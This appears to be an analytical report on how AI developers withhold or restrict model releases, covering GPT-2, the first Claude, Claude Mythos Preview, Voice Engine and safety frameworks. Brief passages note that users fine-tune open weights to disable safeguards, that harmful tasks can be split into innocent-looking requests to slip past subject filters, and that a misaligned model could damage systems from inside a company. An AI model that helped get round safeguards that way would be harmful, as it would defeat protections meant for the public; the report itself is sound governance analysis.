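# Internal norms and legal obligations in documented AI release decisions

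## How a release decision is made, and how to tell what changed it

In a release decision, a company that has trained an AI model decides who may use it, when, in what form and with which safeguards. Developers have revised such decisions many times, by postponing launches, limiting models to a few partners, withdrawing products or releasing altered versions. Sometimes the pressure came from employees, a written policy or a board within the company, and sometimes a statute, a court or a government official forced the change. The difference matters because a company can drop its own rule whenever it likes but cannot drop a law.

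For some years, developers held nearly all the power to decide how their AI systems were released. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body responsible for writing one. Legislatures have since claimed some of that power, and a single decision may now result from both a company policy and a regulator's letter.

### Forms of release

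The core of a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it. A developer's ability to withdraw a release therefore depends largely on who has the file.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before it is released, often before the public has heard of it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe companies increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. In ordinary speech this is not a release, but the law may count it as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, examined how legal texts use the word "deploy" and concluded that in most cases it could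 cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. A company can switch the model off for its staff at any time, but the code and research the model has already produced will remain.

A developer can extend access to selected partners, which are organisations it has approved, normally under written terms. A paid API (application programming interface) widens access further by letting customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. A public app gives ordinary people the same kind of access through a website or a phone. In all these arrangements the weights can stay on the developer's machines. The developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut off a customer. It can also repair the model for everybody at once, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies as a main advantage of closed models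 over downloadable ones.

Developers can withdraw hosted access, and the large ones do so routinely. OpenAI promises in its published retirement rules to give at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks. The company reserves the right to act sooner where safety or compliance requires it.

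Reversing a release, however, disrupts people who already rely on the model. In October 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would switch off several text-to-speech models in January 2027. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) describes the effect on an audio newsletter that Snell had built on one of them six months earlier. Replacing the model took a week of testing and raised the bill from pennies to dollars a month, and the new setup transcribes every audio file back into text to catch invented or missing words. Another firm, Listen Later, had built its whole business on the same set of voices, and many of its users are visually impaired. These are small cases, but they show why a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model whose release it would readily have delayed.

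Downloadable weights are the exception to this, because nobody can recall the file once it is public. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find or keep another copy. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

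A developer may try to manage risk by staged release, making a model available in steps while it watches for harm. This works only as long as the developer controls the steps. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A company can still change its mind after releasing a hosted model, but any restraint on open weights has to come before publication.

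The labels that companies give these forms of release can be misleading. "General availability" ordinarily means that any customer can sign up. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog*, its running list of product changes, announced that the biology model GPT-Rosalind was "generally available through the trusted-access program" for approved life-sciences research. In ordinary terms, that is partner access, because customers without approval can't use the model.

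### Internal norms, legal obligations and the cases between

An internal norm is a rule, habit or expectation inside a company that no outside body can enforce. It may be a formal policy overseen by a committee, or only a shared sense among engineers that certain things should not be released. A legal obligation is a duty that a court, regulator or government can enforce against the company. A voluntary commitment, such as a public promise to a government to test models before launch, has no legal force of its own, so it counts as a norm, even though breaking it may be embarrassing.

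Many decisions fall between the two. A legislature may be debating a bill, or a regulator may have warned that it will act, and the company changes its plans before it has any legal duty to do so. The company may naturally describe the change as its own idea. But if the original plan would have gone ahead without the threat of legal action, that threat largely caused the change, and the right entry is "threatened" rather than "none".

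An informal government request is harder to classify because the company may lawfully refuse it, but both sides know that the official who asks may also control export licences or public contracts, or be able to open an investigation. The classification depends on which powers the official held at the time and whether anyone mentioned them. A polite letter from an agency with no authority over the company, for example, is little more than advice.

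A statute can make an existing company policy binding, as California's SB 53 does for certain published safety policies. Such a policy is an internal norm before the statute takes effect and a legal obligation afterward, so its classification depends on the date of the release decision. Specialists sometimes classify the same document differently. Charnock and colleagues list the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the emerging regulation that requires developers to file periodic reports, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the same code a non-binding instrument.

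### Four questions for each case

To compare cases as different as a postponed chatbot and a national-security order, we have to ask the same questions about each: (1) what changed for users; (2) whether a legal duty was in force or threatened; (3) what the developer lost because of the change; and (4) how long the change lasted and what ended it.

The effect on users is the least disputable of these, so it is the best place to begin. Assessing it means comparing what customers could do after the decision with what they could do before it, or would have been able to do under the company's stated plan. Companies sometimes announce caution without changing access.

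The useful facts about a legal duty are the text of the rule, its date and the body that could enforce it. The existence of a duty does not show that it influenced a decision, because a company can be subject to a statute and hold a model back for unrelated reasons.

The real test of an internal norm is whether a developer follows it when doing so means a loss. The developer may lose sales, staff time or ground to a competitor, but it may also gain favourable publicity or avoid a lawsuit. Companies rarely publish figures for these losses and gains, so outsiders can often estimate only their direction and rough size. If a company gave up almost nothing to follow a norm, that is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had much more to lose.

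Duration distinguishes a two-week pause from a permanent refusal. Why a restriction ended is at least as informative as how long it lasted. The developer may have built the missing safeguard, a rival may have launched a similar product, a court may have lifted an order, or the model may have become obsolete.

### A worked example: OpenAI's Voice Engine

Voice Engine, a model OpenAI developed in late 2022, uses a text and a 15-second recording of a person to produce speech that closely resembles that person's voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, disclosed that a small group of partners had been testing the model since late 2023. One partner used it to translate videos in the speaker's own voice. Doctors at the health system Lifespan used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a recording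 made for a school project. OpenAI said it would preview the technology but "not widely release" it for the time being.

OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's ability to clone a voice from a recording of the customer's choice, and users lost nothing they already had. Millions of people could already hear the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it had powered ChatGPT's spoken mode since September 2023 and a public text-to-speech interface, with six preset voices, since that November.

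OpenAI cited no legal duty in its announcement. Its stated reasons were the potential for misuse, the risks in an election year, its own approach to safety and its voluntary commitments. The election risk was topical, as Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's primary. The lack of a stated legal reason does not prove that lawyers played no part, because a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to present its caution as principle. On the public evidence, though, the decision followed an internal norm.

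OpenAI has not published a figure for what the decision cost it. Fortune noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, and OpenAI left that market to them. It had applied for a trademark on the name just over a week before the announcement, which suggests that it had commercial plans. But OpenAI kept selling the preset voices, and the announcement advertised both the technology and the company's prudence, so the net cost was probably modest. The protective effect may have been modest too, because a would-be impersonator could buy the same service elsewhere.

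When OpenAI released new audio models in March 2025, developers still could not clone a voice. OpenAI wrote only that it was exploring ways to let them use custom voices consistent with its safety standards. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "Custom voices" as added for eligible customers on 15 December 2025, a little over twenty months after the original announcement. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presented this as broader access and explained the remaining limit as a way to ensure safe use.

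That limit was still in place in late October 2026. In its developer guide, OpenAI directs customers who want to clone a voice to its sales team. An approved customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and then a sample in a matching voice. An organisation may create at most 20 such voices. In 2024 OpenAI had said that any broad deployment should come with a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent figures. The consent recording closely follows the first safeguard, but the guide describes no such list. Since 16 October 2026 any API customer has been able to create a voice from a written description instead of a recording, but the guide forbids requests to imitate a named person.

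OpenAI has extended the cloning function from a handful of testers to approved customers, but has never made it generally available. Voice Engine itself is being phased out. The models that OpenAI will switch off in January 2027, to Snell's annoyance, include tts-1 and tts-1-hd, which belong to the text-to-speech interface that Voice Engine powered.

Caution explains the delay better than obsolescence does, though obsolescence may explain part of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed in its report on the March 2025 models that GPT-4o, a newer model that handles speech directly, appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. If so, OpenAI may have lost interest in releasing the older model for reasons unrelated to safety. But OpenAI also kept voice cloning closed on the newer models, and when it opened the function, it included a consent check. It remains unknown how much of this caution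 was ethical and how much was legal or commercial.

### Kinds of evidence and how each can mislead

Nearly everything in the Voice Engine case comes from OpenAI's own pages, which is common but not ideal. As a rough guide, sources on release decisions deserve more trust when their authors would face worse consequences for being wrong.

Sworn testimony is the strongest evidence, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can usually ask follow-up questions. But witnesses answer only the questions they are asked. They may also own shares in the company or have a quarrel with it, and they often describe meetings from years earlier.

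A regulator's order comes next. It is better evidence of the existence and date of a legal duty than any witness's account. Its findings of fact are less reliable, because the company may have settled without contesting them. An order also cannot show that the company would have acted differently without the regulator's intervention.

Internal documents, such as emails and board minutes, are useful because people generally didn't write them for the public. But they can mislead, because a litigant or leaker chooses which pages come out. A memo expressing alarm may reflect the view of a single employee whom everyone else overruled.

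Company statements rank lower as evidence, but some are more reliable than others. Technical documentation is reliable on what customers can do, since thousands of developers would notice an error within hours. On that question, a changelog entry is better evidence than an executive's sworn recollection. Announcements that explain why the company acted deserve much less trust, because the company controls the story and outsiders can seldom check it.

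Anonymous reports rank last as evidence because the reader cannot judge whether the source was present for the decision or what the source wants. They are still worth considering because they are often the only record of a decision that a company preferred not to announce, and they become much stronger if a document or a named witness later confirms them.

### Why the cases do not yield a rate

The public record is too incomplete to calculate what percentage of withheld models were held back by choice and what percentage by law. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group within the developer knows that the system exists. A company that announces two withheld models may have shelved twenty others or none, and the public count would be two either way. Solaiman's scale has the same gap, because it is based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

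The visible cases are also a skewed sample. Restraint is good publicity, so companies have reason to announce delays made for safety, and may also cite safety when the real problem was a poor product. Court orders leave public files, but a private phone call from an official leaves no record unless somebody talks, and an employee's objection that succeeds at once may never be written down. Each mechanism therefore appears in the record at a different and unknown fraction of its true frequency, and comparing their totals would mostly measure how well each one is documented.

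Better figures may come to exist without being published. Charnock and colleagues name SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code as sources of periodic reports on internally deployed models, and those reports go privately to the authorities.

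## Models that developers held back by choice

Three withheld language models are documented well enough in public to trace the decisions about them from first to last: GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019; the first version of Anthropic's Claude, from 2022; and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026. Nothing in the public record shows that a regulator, court or statute caused any of these decisions. These cases are therefore the best available evidence on whether an internal norm can keep a finished model off the market without a legal requirement, and for how long.

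### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and the smallest had 124 million. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the larger versions, the training data and the training code because people might use the technology to generate misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

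In the announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that some other researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. The only rule it cited was its Charter, a statement of principles from the previous year, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

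OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. In the meantime it worked with four research institutions on the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard terms of the partnership agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

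The same report describes how OpenAI looked for misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly in response to the press coverage, but the talk had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. It also took place before the public had the full model, so the decline in discussion was poor evidence of what people would do once they had it.

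OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered this too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Accuracy matters because a filter that wrongly flagged even 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

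OpenAI released the full model anyway, citing the lack of strong evidence of misuse and the small gain in credibility over the version already in circulation. The second argument shows a weakness of staged release, because a developer that compares each version only with the one before it can approve a large increase in risk in small steps. The credibility score rose only from 6.72 to 6.91, but OpenAI had released the model that scored 6.72 just three months earlier, and the total rise from 6.07 was more than four times as large.

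Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. The Next Web reported that the laboratory had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who knew of no other researcher who had seen the large model. Anima Anandkumar, also a researcher, accused OpenAI of using the claim of danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton recounted that charge in a blog essay and argued that GPT-2 was ordinary progress that any of dozens of laboratories could match within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing.

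OpenAI replied that it had never meant to present GPT-2 as a known danger. It was unsure whether the model was safe, and it was concerned about text generators in general. This reply partly supports the critics, because most newspaper readers had understood OpenAI to be making a much stronger claim.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, tried to work out whom the delay would stop. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on 8 graphics processors. Replicating GPT-2 in a month would therefore take about 80 processors, at a rental cost of roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. A small organisation could not afford this, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign easily could. The delay might therefore hinder people who wanted to study and counter such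 campaigns more than those most likely to run them. Howard still saw some value in a few months' warning, like the notice security researchers give when they privately report a software flaw before publishing it, but declined to say whether OpenAI should release the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay outright.

GPT-2 brought OpenAI headlines in February, and OpenAI then spent nine months negotiating agreements, monitoring forums and building a detector. Sincere concern explains that work better than a publicity stunt does. The concern may still have been misplaced, and OpenAI made only a modest sacrifice. It was not selling GPT-2, so it lost some goodwill among researchers and some staff time, but no obvious revenue.

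### The first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. The company disclosed this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It explained that it did not want to speed up progress in the field, so it generally did not publish work that made AI more capable.

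Anthropic made this disclosure on 8 March 2023, the same month it launched Claude. The public learned of the restraint only as it ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked on it while it lasted. Later accounts add detail but still come largely from Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, places the decision in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026, NDTV reported that Amodei had given the same explanation on a podcast.

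A Reuters investigation that Inside Retail reprinted in June 2026 cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. These sources are anonymous, but their account supports the claim that Anthropic had a chatbot project before ChatGPT came out. We have only the company's word for why it was waiting, though Amodei has told the story consistently.

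According to Reuters, the rumours led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order a competing product as quickly as possible. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Altman's order. On the podcast, Amodei described Anthropic's reaction as being that someone else had started the arms race, "so now we can release our model". In a 2023 statement, Anthropic said that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

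Neither explanation refers to Claude passing a safety test. Anthropic did carry out safety research during the delay, but the norm it describes was a rule against going first, which stops applying once a competitor releases a model, whatever the state of the research. This is a considerably weaker promise than refusing to release a model until it is safe. It may also be more realistic, since keeping Claude private would have done little to prevent a race once ChatGPT was available.

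Amodei thinks that holding Claude back probably delayed the AI race by a few months. This is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have launched it in the summer of 2022, because OpenAI took only two weeks to respond to a rumour and would presumably have responded at least as fast to a product. But the Reuters account also suggests that OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months earlier because an unreleased Claude existed, which would have offset part of the delay.

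Holding back the first Claude probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo put the likely loss in the billions of dollars, and Reuters reported that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Nobody has published a calculation, and a company of 50 people might not have been able to turn an early launch into a product on ChatGPT's scale. Perrigo also found that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more because of the decision, and Anthropic was competing for staff and investors partly on that reputation. Even allowing for this benefit and the uncertainty about the loss, the first Claude is the clearest of the three cases in which a developer gave up something valuable.

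### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's later decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview was public almost from the start. On 7 April 2026 the company published the model's *System Card* (2026), the first it had issued for a model it was not putting on general sale.

The earliest documented decision concerned the use of a model by Anthropic's own staff. Signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems if employees used it on them. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before making an early version widely available inside the company. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. This short delay may have mattered more than the later decision about customers because, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed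 out in *Claude Mythos*, a badly misaligned model could already do fatal damage from inside the company. One day is a short time to look for such a fault, and Anthropic acknowledged that it found problems in its own safety processes after internal use had begun.

Testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. This ability can help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic cited the ability as its main reason for not making the model generally available.

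Instead the company set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. About 50 organisations took part at first, and their terms of access restricted them to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

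The programme gives partners time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers obtain something similar, so the delay protects people only to the extent that repairs keep up. Anthropic reported in May that verifying flaws, notifying the people responsible and writing patches now took longer than finding them. Ordinary users gain no protection from a flaw's discovery until it is repaired, and the published total does not show how many people were safer by the time Anthropic widened access.

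### What the footnote means

Anthropic said in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its published safety framework. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

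Anthropic also did not name any statute, regulator or official that had demanded the restriction, so on the public record neither law nor written policy required it. Anthropic's leaders looked at what the model could do and decided not to sell it, which makes Mythos Preview an unusually pure example of an internal norm. Different managers could have released the same model without breaking any rule that Anthropic had cited, and outsiders would have had no written rule to hold them to.

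Mowshowitz found it alarming that applying the policy had not revealed the danger and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic had held back anyway, and concluded that "it is all a matter of trust". A framework for catastrophes needn't cover every reason to restrict a product, but this limits what outsiders can learn from the policy. If the most consequential release decision of the spring fell outside it, nobody could have predicted that decision by reading it.

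### Other explanations for withholding Mythos

Four other motives could have produced the same decision, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most serious alternative explanation for the delay of Claude Mythos is a shortage of computing power. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors this was the real cause. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same investors, so its claim is weaker evidence, but there were other signs of strain. Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) that paying customers complained in April 2026 that existing Claude models had become worse, and that some suspected Anthropic was diverting capacity to Mythos. Anthropic said it had adjusted the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, but denied that computing constraints or Mythos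 had anything to do with it.

When Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the public in June, it blocked requests about particular dangerous subjects, which suggests that a shortage of computing capacity was not its only reason for restricting access in April. A company that was only short of capacity would be expected to ration use by price or quantity, and would have no reason to treat a question about hacking differently from an equally long question about tax. However, Anthropic may have acquired more capacity between April and June. Concern about misuse and a shortage of capacity could both have been motives, and if Anthropic could not have served many customers in April anyway, it gave up less by turning them away.

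Critics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity with Mythos, as they had accused OpenAI with GPT-2. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, who said that Anthropic had not substantiated the model's abilities and that vague marketing language could obscure the evidence. This criticism was stronger in April, when outsiders could check only part of the evidence, than it is now that partners have spent months using the model on their own software. The figure of ten thousand flaws comes from Anthropic and probably includes some that nobody had yet confirmed. However, Google, which sells competing models, and Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI, both had access to the model and good reason to complain if the claims were empty. Anthropic surely welcomed the attention,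 but the ability that attracted it appears to have been real.

Withholding a model can also give its developer a commercial advantage by reserving the best tool for its own staff. Anthropic's technical staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could use a comparable model. Mowshowitz quotes a survey from the system card in which employees estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The advantage over competitors was smaller, since their programmers also had AI tools. Anthropic began selling an equivalent model in June, which suggests that the head start was a welcome side effect of withholding Mythos Preview rather than the main purpose.

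Fear of lawsuits or regulation is the hardest motive to test. If a customer had used Mythos Preview to disable a hospital or a bank, victims would have sued and officials would have asked why Anthropic had sold the tool. Its lawyers must have considered this. But no published document or witness account shows that an official threatened the company over general release, and a general worry about liability is not a legal duty. The entry for this case should be "none known", since evidence may still emerge.

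Anthropic's own explanation best fits its later conduct. Limited computing power is the most likely additional cause, and it would mainly affect how much credit the company deserves.

### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners. Both have the same underlying capabilities but different safeguards.

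When a Fable 5 customer asks about a high-risk subject, such as certain areas of cybersecurity or biology, safeguards stop the model from answering. In most cases Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model from earlier in the year, answers instead, Fortune (2026) reported. The customer sees a message that the weaker model is responding. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to detect malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised not to train new models on that data.

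This arrangement lets a developer make separate release decisions about different abilities of one model. Anyone who received GPT-2's weights received everything the model could do, but Anthropic can sell Fable 5's help with accounting or ordinary programming and reserve its most dangerous skills for organisations it has approved. Most customers seem to lose little. According to DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5, tested with the fallback in place, came first in a general ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. The arrangement disadvantages security researchers and biologists outside the partner programme, who may get a weaker answer to a legitimate question, and businesses that would rather Anthropic kept no record of their requests.

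The design depends on recognising dangerous requests and on hosted access, since users could strip such safeguards from downloaded weights. In discussing whether a model could judge its users' intentions, Mowshowitz had warned in April that people can break a harmful task into smaller requests that look innocent out of context. A safeguard that screens requests by subject has much the same problem.

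Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fast engineering could explain the change, and so could a greater willingness to accept risk once the product was ready to sell. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often the safeguards miss a harmful request, and Penn's statement of confidence cannot replace that figure. Three days after the release, a US government order forced both models off the market.

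### How long restraint lasted, and whether rivals followed

| Model | Time withheld from the public | What ended it | What other developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 9 months | OpenAI completed its planned stages | Several adopted similar caution, while others published comparable or larger models |
| First Claude | Roughly 7 to 12 months, depending on when training finished | A competitor's launch | OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT |
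| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 weeks from the announcement, 15 from internal use | New safeguards on a successor | No clear case of imitation |

The three periods are too few to show a trend, and they measure slightly different things. Anthropic ended the Mythos restriction for ordinary purposes but reserved the unrestricted form for partners. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later wrote that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, which puts nine weeks near the short end of the range.

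OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model was the most successful in spreading a norm of restraint to other developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, chose not to release some of its own. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the company AI21 released only a version of its model about as large as those already available. Solaiman and colleagues also describe Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, but none had publicly released a full-size version.

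Although nothing enforced this restraint, it lasted about six months because the community was small, its members could talk to one another, and hardly anyone was losing money by waiting. It began to fail when two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By November, the full GPT-2 was no longer the largest publicly available model, so the last stage of the delay did little to protect people.

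Competitors could not follow Anthropic's example in 2022 because it had not told them that it was waiting. Amodei has compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Secrecy makes that problem worse. OpenAI heard that a rival had a chatbot and assumed that it had to hurry, when the rival was trying not to start a race. Google also had unreleased chatbots, so at least two companies were holding back without any agreement, and one launch was enough to end the restraint of both.

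Anthropic avoided that mistake with Mythos Preview by announcing the restriction and explaining it. Its main competitor responded by telling investors that Anthropic lacked the computing power to release the model more widely. OpenAI's later trusted-access programme for GPT-Rosalind resembles Glasswing in form, but OpenAI had already limited Voice Engine two years before Glasswing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

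## Written safety thresholds and what happened when models reached them

Anthropic's leaders decided to withhold Mythos Preview after seeing what it could do. A safety framework is meant to settle such decisions in advance. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets the level at which that ability would require better protection, and writes down what it will do if a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

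These frameworks began as voluntary commitments. How well they restrain a developer depends on whether it treats a model differently once the model reaches a threshold, and whether it keeps the threshold unchanged as models approach it.

### From test to publication

The cycle starts with tests of what a model can do. For biological weapons, these range from written questions to trials in which volunteers plan an attack or do laboratory work with and without the model's help.

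Staff then compare the results with a threshold, which for biology is roughly the same at all three companies. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each one, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches the level.

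A model that reaches a safety threshold needs stronger safeguards. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, or better ones, on models with this biological ability. These include classifiers (separate models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the weights. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a model's general release.

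Executives give the final approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of the board. They need both bodies' approval only when their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes a recommendation. The company's leadership may reject it, and the board may reverse the leadership's decision. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide.

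Companies publish their safety documentation last, sometimes weeks after releasing a model. Google opened a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model. Since 2026, it has also published a partly redacted Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. These reports do not have to coincide with launches, so a new model may be on sale for months before a report covers it. However, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

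Each company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. OpenAI amends its rules through the same process it uses for launch decisions. No regulator or outside reviewer has a vote at either company.

A company may not even need to amend its framework, because it also interprets the text. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer does the interpreting. OpenAI's reading of its own framework became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, when a watchdog group accused the company of releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required.

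### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had applied them to any model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as a control group that had only the internet. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the previous, weaker standard.

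Customers received the whole model, with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of questions, mainly about biological weapons. Without the policy, they would probably have received it without those blocks. Some legitimate researchers lost answers they could have used. For everyone else the difference was small, if Anthropic's earlier research is a guide. In January 2025 its researchers reported that a version of the classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. Users could not see the protections against theft, such as limits on how fast data could leave the servers holding the weights.

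No law required any of this in May 2025, and nothing public shows that the launch date moved. Anthropic had warned in February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, and it had been preparing them since at least the previous October. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed the change "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, which is probably true because the engineers had a deadline and a published standard to meet.

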